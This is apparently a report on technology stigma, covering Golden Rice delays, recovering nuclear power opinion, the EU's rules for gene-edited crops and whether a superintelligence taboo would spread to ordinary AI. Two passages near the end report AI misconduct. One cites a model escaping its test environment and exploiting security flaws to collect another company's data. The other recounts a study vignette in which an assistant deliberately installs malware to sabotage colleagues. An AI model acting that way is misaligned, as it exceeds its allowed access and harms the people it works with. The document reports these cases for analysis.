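Stone and Glover (2016) argued in *Disembedding grain* that Golden Rice was late because it didn't grow well enough. More than 14 years after IRRI began work, its best varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical plants without the new genes. Few farmers would accept a smaller harvest to improve their customers' nutrition.

Evidence from India supports this more strongly than anything Stone and Glover cite. Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines*, bred GR2-R into Swarna, a widely grown Indian variety. Plants that inherited the new genes from both parents were pale and dwarfed, and yielded 8.3 grams of grain, compared with 23.2 grams from sister plants without the new genes. The new genes had landed in a gene that helps move a growth hormone around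 the plant. Even if India's government had welcomed Golden Rice in 2012, GR2-R would not have provided a crop worth planting.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation had slowed them down. Regulators assess each event separately, and each assessment is expensive, so the project relied on one event and bred it slowly into one variety after another. In his own reply, which the Genetic Literacy Project published, Dubock complained that by October 2011 the chosen seed had reached institutes in only two countries.

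If each event had a 40 percent chance of producing a good crop and took five years to test, breeders who tested one event at a time would wait 12.5 years on average for a success. Breeders who tested six at once would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success within five years.

The rules didn't stop all such testing, since IRRI had nine events in confined trials by 2008. The project still chose GR2-R the next year. It seems fair to blame GR2-R's failure on biology and a bad choice, and the long delay in correcting it on regulation.

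Vandalism probably mattered much less. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Anti-GMO activists can't be blamed for Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise* (2016), Stone plays down the effect of the 2013 attack. The trials at the time tested GR2-R, which breeders later abandoned, so the lost data can't have delayed the rice by much.

When the Nobel laureates wrote their letter in 2016, field trials of GR2-E had been running for only about a year. The charge that Greenpeace had already caused mass deaths by blocking a finished product was therefore wrong.

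### The opponents' case

Greenpeace's main argument is that companies use Golden Rice to win approval for more profitable GM crops. This suspicion has some basis. Stone and Glover recount that after the European revolt against GM food, an industry body produced about $250 million worth of publicity. Its advertisements featured Golden Rice as early as 2000, when no farmer could grow it. In 2009 the biotechnologist Roger Beachy said the rice had "helped save many, many lives", although it was still in trials.

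But misleading advertisements don't make the rice harmful. Its inventors arranged for public institutes to receive it free, and farmers would be allowed to save and replant the seed, so the usual complaint about patents hardly applies. If activists block a useful crop to keep others out, malnourished children are the ones harmed. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that banning a whole class of products can make sense if it is very expensive to tell the harmful ones from the rest. As with the jars of food, that argument is weak once a test exists, and regulators already assess GM crops one at a time.

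Greenpeace also says that the project diverts money from methods that work, such as a more varied diet. Its best example is the Philippines, where the government ran supplement and education programmes and a 2000 law required companies to add vitamin A to common foods. The share of children with vitamin A deficiency fell from 40.1 percent in 2003 to 15.2 percent in 2008, without any Golden Rice. Swamy and colleagues cite later figures of between 19.6 and 27.9 percent for infants and preschool children, so the improvement may not have lasted.

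Capsules and fortified foods have to reach the same families year after year, and India's capsule programme has long missed many of them. Rice that families already grow or buy could reach some of those people at little extra cost. Wesseler and Zilberman cite an estimate that Golden Rice would cost $3.10 to $19.40 for each life-year it saved in India, which is cheaper than the alternatives, but researchers made that estimate before any farmer had grown the crop.

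The rice also may not reach the children who need it. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020), in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory*, point out that many families at risk don't grow rice, or are unlikely to adopt the varieties that carry the new genes. WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* adds that someone would have to produce the seed in marketable quantities. These problems are reasons to subsidise the rice or serve it in schools, and they make large estimates of lives lost less believable.

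The nutritional benefit to deficient children is also uncertain. A feeding trial in China found that one serving of Golden Rice could provide more than half of a child's recommended daily intake of vitamin A, but the children were well nourished and ate the rice with fat, which the body needs to absorb beta-carotene. Deficient children often eat little fat and have gut parasites, so they may benefit less. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers had breached ethical rules, although an investigation found no problem with the data. Critics feared that the beta-carotene would break down in storage. Dubock replied that IRRI's breeders counted only what remained after two months, when most of the loss had already happened, and allowed for a further 20 percent loss in cooking.

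None of these doubts would justify a ban. If the rice is safe but helps only a little, the main loss is the money spent on it. But the doubts do support Greenpeace's view that public money might do more good elsewhere.

### Dividing the delay

Wesseler and Zilberman's starting date of 2002 was optimistic, but it is a convenient point from which to measure the delay in the Philippines, where the record is clearest:

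| Period | Years | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2016 | 15 | Too little beta-carotene, then a faulty event |
| 2017 to mid-2021 | 4.5 | Safety assessment and approval |
| Mid-2021 to April 2024 | 3 | Producing seed and introducing it to farmers |
| April 2024 to the end of 2026 | 2.5 | The court order |

Opponents are directly responsible only for the last period. Their share of the earlier delay depends on how much stricter they made the rules. Suppose lighter rules would have saved five of the breeding years and three of the approval years. If opponents had no influence on the rules, they account for 2.5 of the 25 years, or a tenth. If they caused all of the extra strictness, they account for 10.5 years, or about two fifths. The lower half of that range seems more likely for the Philippines, whose regulators approved a GM maize in 2002.

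Opposition has probably mattered more in India, where the government suspended Bt eggplant after its own regulators had cleared it. Breeders who saw that decision had less reason to hurry with another GM food. But the GR2-R plants failed in Indian trials for reasons unrelated to politics, so it is not credible to blame opposition for all of the 1.4 million lost life-years.

In Bangladesh, where more than half of preschool children have at least a mild vitamin A deficiency, breeding problems are a much weaker explanation for the delay. The GR2-E version of BRRI dhan29, a variety that covers about a quarter of the country's irrigated rice land in the dry season, grew as well as the ordinary version, according to Biswas, Swamy and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Field Evaluation of Near-Isogenic Lines of GR2-EBRRI dhan29 Golden Rice*. It also contained about twice as much carotenoid as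 the Philippine varieties. Regulators received an application in November 2017 and were still reviewing it two years later, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines approves nutritionally-enhanced GMO Golden Rice for human consumption*. They had approved Bt eggplant in 2013, so a general refusal to allow GM food can't explain the wait.

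## What reverses a technology stigma?

While Golden Rice waited for courts and regulators, nuclear power was becoming popular again. By the mid-2020s, American support had returned to about its level before the 2011 Fukushima accident, and several governments that had planned to close reactors were keeping them. Building new reactors has gone much more slowly. Europe took a different approach to crops in 2026, keeping its rules for GM plants but exempting many gene-edited ones.

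### How far opinion recovered

Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour using nuclear energy, and its *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that support in March 2025 was one point below the 2010 record. A year later, Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that a record share wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear energy. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports a similar rise in support for building more plants. Bisconti (2026), a pollster close to the nuclear industry, reports the highest level of support in *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*. In Japan, the Asahi newspaper has asked since 2013 about restarting the reactors that closed after Fukushima, and The Star's *Embracing a nuclear-powered future* (2026)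 reports that a slim majority is now in favour.

| Poll | What people favour | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US | Using nuclear energy | 44% (2016) | 61% (2025) |
| Gallup, US | More emphasis on nuclear power | 32% (2019) | 46% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center, US | More nuclear plants | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
| Bisconti, US | Using nuclear energy | about half (1983) | 77% (2026) |
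| Asahi, Japan | Restarting reactors | 28% (2013) | 51% (2026) |

Bisconti's 77 percent equals an earlier record, after a dip to 72 percent in 2025. Gallup's 2025 figure was 11 points lower than Bisconti's, although the two pollsters ask almost the same question. Bisconti's answers add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently couldn't say they had no opinion. That explains at most about 4 points of the gap, because only about 4 percent of Gallup's respondents had no opinion. The rest probably comes from how each pollster finds its respondents, which Bisconti does through an online panel.

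Much of the support is mild. In Bisconti's survey, 30 percent strongly favoured nuclear energy and 5 percent strongly opposed it, which leaves about two thirds in the middle. People also like reactors less when the reactors are close to home. Gallup found 53 percent against building a plant in their area, down from 63 percent in 2001. Bisconti reports that 70 percent would accept a small reactor beside the nearest existing plant, but that plant may be 100 miles away.

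Bisconti also found that only 58 percent of people thought most of their community favoured nuclear energy, and took this as evidence that a stigma remains. That interpretation may be right, since people who expect disapproval tend to keep quiet, but some respondents may not know what their neighbours think.

European opinion moved the same way but varies widely between countries. In EU surveys summarised in the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, an industry compilation, the share of people expecting nuclear power to improve their lives rose in 24 of 35 countries between 2021 and 2024. According to Radio Prague International's *Czech Republic leads EU in trust for nuclear energy, survey finds*, 77 percent of Czechs viewed nuclear energy positively in 2024, while 67 percent of Austrians viewed it negatively. Europeans still favour renewables over nuclear energy,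 by 56 percent to 32 percent, when asked what could help the EU give up fossil fuels, according to a 2026 survey published by the European External Action Service.

### Announcements and construction

Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal a 2003 law that required the country's reactors to close. Two of them may now run until 2035, but Belgium still shut two others later in 2025. In June 2025 the World Bank lifted its ban on financing nuclear power. In March 2026 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake" (Xie and Van Trieste 2026). She also announced a €200 million guarantee for investment in new nuclear technologies, which is about 1.5 percent of the roughly €13 billion that France's newest reactor cost.

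In the United States, President Trump signed four executive orders in 2025 to expand nuclear capacity. Companies also plan to reopen three closed plants: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and the Three Mile Island reactor that did not melt down, which its owner has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center. Palisades was due to reopen in 2025 but missed that date.

Japan has gone furthest in reversing an actual shutdown. It had 54 reactors before Fukushima, and 33 remain operable. In January 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the fifteenth Japanese reactor to restart. An alarm interrupted the first attempt within hours, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). TEPCO has put off restarting the next reactor there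 until 2029 or 2030 (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2026).

Japan's government also wants new reactors. In July 2026 it set a target of replacing up to five by the 2040s and up to 14 by the 2050s, its first such targets since the accident, and parliament allowed public financing for the work (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026). The companies that would have to build the reactors have reacted cautiously, according to *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung* (Ziegler, 2026).

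Some governments did not reverse their policies against nuclear power. Germany is dismantling its reactors, Austria has a constitutional ban, and Spain's government still planned in 2025 to close all its reactors by 2035. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Most people who voted in a referendum that August wanted it reopened, but there were too few yes votes for the referendum to pass.

Despite their announcements, the countries whose reversals on nuclear power got the most attention were building almost no reactors at the start of 2025. About 60 reactors were under construction worldwide, nearly half of them in China. The United States was building no commercial power reactors, and the EU was building one, in Slovakia. Japan had two unfinished reactors, both begun before Fukushima.

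CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, says the main obstacle in Europe is money and warns that delays like those of the past would now be "financially lethal". Delay combined with borrowing also ruined many American projects in the 1970s and 1980s. More favourable opinion can remove some causes of delay, such as lawsuits and local vetoes, but it doesn't make builders more competent or loans cheaper.

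### Why did people change their minds?

Rising energy prices best fit the timing of the increase in Japanese support for restarting nuclear reactors. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reports that polls by the newspaper Asahi found about 30 percent support year after year, then 38 percent in 2022 and 51 percent in February 2023. Between the last two polls, Russia invaded Ukraine and fuel prices soared. In the 2023 poll, 81 percent said that rising energy costs had become a greater burden. Free Malaysia Today's *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima* (2022) reports that support in polls by Nikkei, another newspaper, rose from 44 to 53 percent between September 2021 and March 2022, amid warnings of power shortages in Tokyo. Nikkei asked about restarts "if safety can be ensured", which sets aside the main objection, but this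 wording can't explain the rise if Nikkei asked a similar question both times.

Support in Japan has not grown since. Asahi's figure was 51 percent again in 2026, and Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) reports a slight fall, from 48.4 percent in July 2022 to 44.7 percent in December 2025. The crisis seems to have caused one large, lasting increase in support.

The United States fits this explanation less well. Gallup suggests that low petrol prices helped make nuclear energy unpopular in 2016, and that inflation since 2021 may have helped public support recover. But the share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy fell from 47 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025, while support for nuclear energy kept rising. Perhaps the crisis gave politicians of both parties a reason to endorse nuclear power, and they kept endorsing it after the public became less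 worried.

High energy prices don't reverse the stigma in every country. Austria bought most of its gas from Russia before the war in Ukraine and was hit hard by the price shock, yet it remained hostile to nuclear power. Austrians had rejected their only nuclear plant in a 1978 referendum, before it ever ran, so they had no idle reactor to restart, whereas Japan had dozens.

Supporters of nuclear power cite climate change most often, but it may not explain why support grew. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of Americans who wanted more plants mentioned clean or low-carbon energy. Yet Americans' views on climate change had barely moved since 2013 while nuclear power gained support, according to Nuclear News' *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* (2024). Pew also found that support for solar and wind power has dropped by double digits since 2020, mostly among Republicans, whose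 support for nuclear plants rose by 16 points. People moved mainly by climate change wouldn't have turned against wind farms. Climate change is a more plausible cause among Democrats, whose support for nuclear plants rose by 15 points.

Data centres' demand for nuclear power came too late to explain most of the rise in American support for more nuclear plants. Support had already risen from 43 percent in 2020 to 56 percent by May 2024, which was 13 of the eventual 16 points (Pew Research Center, 2025). Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from the reopened reactor at Three Mile Island only in September 2024. Data centres are also unpopular, and Gallup found that seven in ten Americans would oppose one in their area. Their owners matter more as customers, because a reactor is easier to finance when a company promises to buy its output for 20 years.

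Generational change is too slow to explain the recent rise in Japanese support for restarting reactors. Young Japanese support restarts the most, with 66 percent of those aged 18 to 29 in favour, according to the National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster*. If 2 percent of adults died each year and young people replaced them, and 66 percent of the newcomers favoured restarts compared with 30 percent of those who died, support would rise by about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, the 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 would have taken about 18 years. In the United States, young people aren't consistently more supportive of nuclear power. Adults under 35 are more willing than those over 55 to accept a local plant, but Republicans under 30 are 14 points less likely than the oldest Republicans to want more plants in general.

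Japanese support stayed flat for almost a decade after the accident, and American support was lowest five years after it, whereas fading memory should also produce a gradual rise. Still, forgetting may have made the later jump possible, since it seems unlikely that 51 percent of Japanese would have supported restarts in 2012, however high their electricity bills.

Some well-known environmentalists changed sides long before the public did. Stewart Brand argued for nuclear power in a 2009 book, and the British columnist George Monbiot announced his support within days of the Fukushima accident, but public support in the United States then fell for five years. The environmental writer Mark Lynas dropped his opposition to both nuclear power and GM crops, but public support has recovered only for nuclear power. Such converts may have influenced parties and campaign groups, but there is little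 sign that they changed public opinion.

New reactor designs are an even weaker explanation, because most people haven't heard of them. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, only 24 percent had heard of small modular reactors, which companies hope to build in factories. In 2023, Asahi found the Japanese almost evenly split on building new reactors. 45 percent were in favour, fewer than supported restarting old ones.

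### Which messages move opinion?

In Bisconti's surveys, strong support for nuclear energy rose more after respondents saw a graph than after they read written statements. The graph, used in 2025, showed that nuclear plants produce more than 90 percent of their maximum output over a year, the highest share of the types of power station shown. The share of respondents who strongly favoured nuclear energy rose from 29 to 44 percent, and the share who opposed it fell from 28 to 15 percent. In 2026 respondents read eight statements, four about benefits and four about safety. They rated the statements highly, but strong support rose only from 30 to 33 percent.

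Bisconti suggests that people trust data more than assertions, and that the statements about safety may have reminded them of danger. The tests differed in both format and content, so they can't separate these explanations. Neither seems to have had a control group that answered twice without seeing a message. People who have just seen a favorable graph can also guess which answer the pollster wants. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week.

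British studies cited in *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026) found that people accepted nuclear power more readily as a way to fight climate change, but the researchers called this "reluctant acceptance". Changing the name seems to help even less. When researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 Americans to read about "atomic" or "nuclear" energy, the two groups rated it about equally, and the "atomic" group trusted scientists less. It is also much too late to drop the word "nuclear" quietly, as happened when NMR imaging became MRI.

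### Europe's new category for gene-edited crops

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place. Typically, a molecular tool such as CRISPR cuts the DNA, and the cell repairs the cut, leaving a small change that could also have arisen by chance. The finished plant need not contain a gene from any other species. In 2018, however, the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the same law as GM crops, so they faced the same approval process that had kept nearly all GM crops out of European fields.

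The European Parliament adopted separate rules for "new genomic techniques" on 17 June 2026 (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes two categories under the rules. NGT-1 plants have only a limited number of changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like any other plant. NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes and stay under the GM rules, which require a risk assessment and authorisation before sale. The new rules apply two years after they enter into force, so farmers cannot use them before July 2028.

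The new category frees plants from the stigma if they lack the feature people objected to most, a gene from another species. It doesn't require anyone to change their mind about GM crops, but the rules for those crops stay the same. Golden Rice would still face the old process in Europe, however safe it is, because it contains genes from other species.

The law also excludes from the NGT-1 category any plant engineered to tolerate a weedkiller or produce an insecticide, even if its changes are tiny. The first big GM crops had these traits. The exclusion makes some sense for weedkiller tolerance, because of the problem of resistant weeds, but less for insect resistance, which reduced spraying in Bangladesh.

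Opponents have tried to keep the GMO label on gene-edited plants. A critical statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) calls them "new GMOs" and accuses lawmakers of abolishing minimum rights for consumers, breeders and food companies. The trade press also used the term, in Mishra (2026), *European Parliament backs new GMO rules*. The critics are right that a small change can be harmful. In the 1960s, ordinary breeding produced an American potato with dangerous levels of a natural toxin. The risk is therefore a reason to test all new varieties rather than single out edited ones.

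Farming and food groups strongly supported the EU's regulation on new genomic techniques (NGTs). ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that a coalition of 30 organisations welcomed the law after more than eight years of negotiation. The industry's support matters because supermarkets helped to drive GM food out of Europe in the late 1990s. We don't yet know whether shoppers will accept gene-edited food, because almost none has been on sale in the EU.

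A new category of technology can inherit an old one's reputation if people see the resemblance. Nuclear fusion joins light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones, and it can't melt down like a conventional reactor. Yet *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* (2026) reviews research in which people's attitudes to existing nuclear power predicted their support for fusion better than anything else. People also had more positive associations with "fusion energy" than with "nuclear fusion". Opponents of gene editing are trying to draw attention to its resemblance to earlier genetic modification.

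### What has not come back

American support for nuclear power took 15 years to return to its 2010 level, and in Japan it took 12 years after Fukushima for a narrow majority to support restarting reactors. The stigma on GM crops has lasted longer. Five European governments declared in 1999 that they would block approvals, and 27 years later the EU relaxed its rules only for plants that it no longer treats as GM.

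These cases suggest that a stigma weakens when going without the technology becomes visibly expensive and people can quickly get it back. In Japan, high electricity bills did more to weaken the stigma against nuclear power than years of reassurance, and the existing reactors could be restarted. European shoppers never faced similar pressure to accept GM food, because supermarkets stayed full without it. A policy paper from Theseus (2026) argues that lasting support for nuclear power also needs credible oversight and benefits that consumers can see, above all affordable electricity.

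Trust in plant operators remains fragile. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, and in September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there. According to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), the scandal revived public distrust of nuclear energy. That distrust is reasonable, since residents near the plant need to rely on its earthquake data.

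Other losses are physical. Germany can't restart a reactor it has dismantled. Japan enrolled 177 students in nuclear courses in 2024, down from 317 before the Fukushima accident and 673 in the early 1990s. It also still has no permanent site for its most radioactive waste. The United States has 94 reactors, down from 111 in 1990. Even if a majority now wants more, the engineers and suppliers who built the old ones have mostly retired or moved to other work.

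The stigma on nuclear power stations weakened in Japan without the public having to accept nuclear weapons, which remained strongly taboo. In August 2026, 76 percent of people still supported the country's principles of not making, possessing or hosting them, according to Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles*.

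## Would a taboo on superintelligence spread to other AI?

People who want a taboo on superintelligence hope that it would stay as narrow as Japan's taboo on nuclear weapons. Others fear that it would turn people against AI in general. Their argument has four premises:

1. A taboo strong enough to stop companies and governments from building superintelligence needs widespread dread.
2. Dread attaches to words and images more than to technical definitions.
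3. Ordinary AI shares those words and images.
4. People shun what they dread, or press governments to block it.

If all four are true, a taboo on superintelligence would deprive people of useful AI that carries none of the hazard. But if each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 percent. Many people probably do see ordinary AI as similar to superintelligence, but it is much less certain that people who dread a technology will shun it.

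### What campaigners and critics expect

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about the technology, later began to fear an overreaction. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom and AI Doomers Admit They're Going Too Far* quotes him saying that panic may be "like a big wrecking ball" and could cause a "social stampede to say negative things about AI". But he also thought that concern about AI was still a little too low, which conflicts with the headline. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the same interview, takes him to mean that never building advanced AI would be tragic, and that society might go that far but probably won't.

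Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want nobody to build superintelligence, but they don't want a stigma on technology in general. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the book's website, they champion nuclear energy and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They also applaud the coal burning that industrialised London, despite the lung cancer it caused. They call superintelligence "a very unusual case" because it risks the whole human species, not just customers or bystanders. Their position shows that people who have thought about the issue for years can want a narrow taboo without a broad stigma, but someone who only sees a headline may not make the same distinction.

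In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a much broader moral backlash that would make AI research as disreputable as arms dealing, and said that encouraging one might be a good way to reduce the risk of extinction. In his account, talented people would leave the field, investors would sell their shares, and suppliers from chipmakers to caterers would refuse to deal with AI companies. "Moral contagion flows out in all directions," he wrote. A large corporation that owned one AI laboratory would become tainted as a whole, and would have to sell or close the laboratory. Miller's plan depends on this spread of stigma, which Bostrom treats as a danger.

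One objection to this plan is that stigma does little to an industry that makes a lot of money. Pornography, for example, flourishes even though many people look down on it. Miller replied that pornography is cheap to make, whereas advanced AI needs huge investments and scarce talent, so stigma can hinder it in more ways. He may be right, but much of the same money and talent also goes into ordinary AI, so a stigma that reduced them could hardly avoid being overbroad.

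Miller also expects the outrage to begin with ordinary AI, after it takes people's jobs, imitates their former lovers in sexual chatbots or helps terrorists kill people with drones. The stigma would then spread from existing AI to superintelligence, the opposite direction from the one Bostrom fears. If Miller is right, ordinary AI could become stigmatised even without a campaign against superintelligence.

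Some critics think the fear of superintelligence is itself mistaken. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that its dominance of public debate is "very, very harmful", including for technological development. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, accuses the AI industry of imposing the extinction story on everyone else. If these critics are right, a taboo on superintelligence would be overbroad even if it never spread to other AI.

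Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, defends this view at more length in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He argues that self-improvement always runs into limits, since no amount of programming will let a browser fetch a page before its user asks for it. That is true, but the limits could be far above human ability, just as chess programs have limits but still beat every human player.

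Kaplan also argues that computers have no goals except those people give them. As evidence, he cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and used security flaws to collect information from another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off the model's safeguards for the test, and Kaplan stresses that the model then finished its task and reported the results. The example isn't very reassuring, because much of what people fear about superintelligence is a system that carries out its task in ways nobody wanted.

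### Does a taboo need dread?

The taboo on using nuclear weapons supports the first premise, since Tannenwald links it to widespread revulsion. The protests against GM crops support it less well. Charlie Harrison studied those protests for lessons about pausing AI and concludes in *Go Mobilize?* that "reasoned arguments around risk don't mobilize the public". He advises campaigners to emphasise injustice. In a reply to a reader, he gave the example of companies pressing ahead without democratic input and said the message should be emotionally compelling.

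In a companion piece, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Harrison discloses that he has taken part in AI protests and that he spent only two to four hours on each historical case. But his advice fits the British revolt against GM soya, which shoppers couldn't easily avoid.

If Harrison is right, campaigners could build a taboo with less talk of extinction, but the result might be even broader, because dread of extinction is at least directed at a particular kind of AI. The complaint that companies impose AI on people without asking applies at least as well to today's chatbots as to superintelligence. Harrison also suggests exploring alliances with artists, many of whom object mainly to image generators that already exist.

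Dread of one use of a technology doesn't always spread to its other uses. Chlorine was the first gas to kill soldiers in large numbers in the First World War, and the horror of gas attacks helped create a lasting taboo on chemical weapons, but cities kept adding chlorine to their drinking water. In the 1940s, doctors used a chemical relative of mustard gas as one of the first cancer drugs.

This precedent is encouraging, but the taboo on chemical weapons was relatively easy to keep narrow because it forbids an act, attacking people with chemicals, that is easy to distinguish from ordinary uses of chemicals. A taboo on superintelligence would forbid building something, and the companies most likely to build it also make the AI that people use at work.

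### When the government calls everything "Super Intelligence"

Evidence is mixed on whether a technology's name makes people fear it. Doctors dropped "nuclear" from the name of MRI because they thought the word frightened patients, but Americans rated "atomic" energy about the same as "nuclear" energy. Jordan blames the term "artificial intelligence" for the current alarm and says he saw it coming. Images may matter more than names. *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* showed people murderous machines decades before anyone proposed a taboo on superintelligence, so much of the fear would predate the campaign, and campaigners couldn't fairly be blamed for all of it.

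The US government now uses the term for the most feared kind of AI as its name for all AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order published as The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", as far as the law permits. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term, according to the text quoted in Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026).

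*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order applies the new name to everything existing law defines as AI, which means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A spam filter qualifies because it predicts which emails are junk, and so does software that looks for tumours on a scan. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Giella, writing a week after that period ended, gives only the existing definition.

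Trump's stated reason for the change was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes it as also part of an attempt to improve AI's image, as leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear that a public backlash will hold the technology back. The change may instead make AI's image worse. The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé calls "super" a poor choice because it seems "far more worrisome" than "artificial" (quoted in eNCA, 2026, *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn*).

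The order does nearly the opposite of the MRI renaming, because it labels spam filters and tumour detectors with a word that suggests a danger they don't pose. Around the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Someone who had learned the word from a government website could easily think he wanted to ban the software that reads their medical scans.

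That confusion could make people afraid of the software, as in the spillover argument, or it could make them oppose the ban because they like the software and don't want to lose it. Either outcome would be bad for anyone who wants a narrow taboo. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who objects to the order, wants Congress to reserve the term for models at or near superintelligence, which would avoid the confusion.

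So far the new name has not caught on widely. Lawler reports a YouGov poll from that week in which 53 percent thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence". California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Giella found both terms on federal departments' websites. Some technology companies have been keener. Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia began calling data centres "super intelligence factories". An industry lobbyist told the news agency AFP that companies would use the term mainly when talking to the administration. If that happens, the order may have little effect on what the public fears. The YouGov poll can't settle this, because it measured which name people preferred, not whether the name changed their view of the technology.

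### Do people blame all AI for one system's failure?

People may assume that AI systems are all much the same, even if the systems don't share a name. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this in 13 studies, mostly about AI in government, with 3,724 participants. They had real failures to draw on, such as an Arkansas system that wrongly cut disabled people's hours of care and a Michigan system that falsely accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud.

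Participants in the studies were more inclined to expect mistakes from a second algorithm after a first had made one than from a second official after a first had made one. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to the well-known tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human officials. The average was 1.86 out of 7 for the algorithms and 5.34 for the officials.

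Longoni and colleagues distinguish this effect from a general dislike of algorithms. Someone may willingly rely on an algorithm and still think worse of it after a different one fails. In one study they made the differences between AI systems more noticeable, and the results supported their explanation that people generalise because the systems seem alike.

They doubt that government systems are alike, because agencies build their own or buy them from different contractors. That makes it a mistake to hold one system's failure against another. This is less of a mistake with newer AI, since many products now run on models from a few companies. A flaw in one model is evidence about every product that uses it.

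*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) looked at bad behaviour instead of mistakes. In the first experiment, 720 people read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, at an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing much happened. People who read about the sabotage thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind. The effect was about as strong for human assistants as for chatbots.

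The double standard appeared only in the second experiment, with 684 people. This time the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants judged "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". Ezal's sabotage made people think worse of all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but not of all humans when Ezal was human. This is weaker evidence of a double standard than it seems, because people have met far more humans than AIs, so one story about a human saboteur should barely change their opinion of humanity.

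Neither set of experiments tested a taboo on superintelligence. Participants learned that an AI system in use today had failed or done harm, which can be evidence about similar systems. Under a taboo, people would hear that a system nobody has built yet could be catastrophic, which gives them little reason to think that scan-reading software makes mistakes. The experiments also measured reactions to a single short story, whereas a taboo would develop over years.

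Longoni and colleagues' explanation is still relevant, because people who think all AI is alike may extend a fear of one kind to the others. But a campaign can influence how alike the systems seem. A demand to ban superintelligence implies that other AI is different, while a slogan such as "stop AI" makes no such distinction. A better test would be to warn some people about superintelligence, say nothing about it to others, and then ask both groups whether a hospital should use AI to find tumours.

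### What a billion users change

Many people still use AI despite public fear of it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. At least some people must therefore use AI regularly and also want limits on it.

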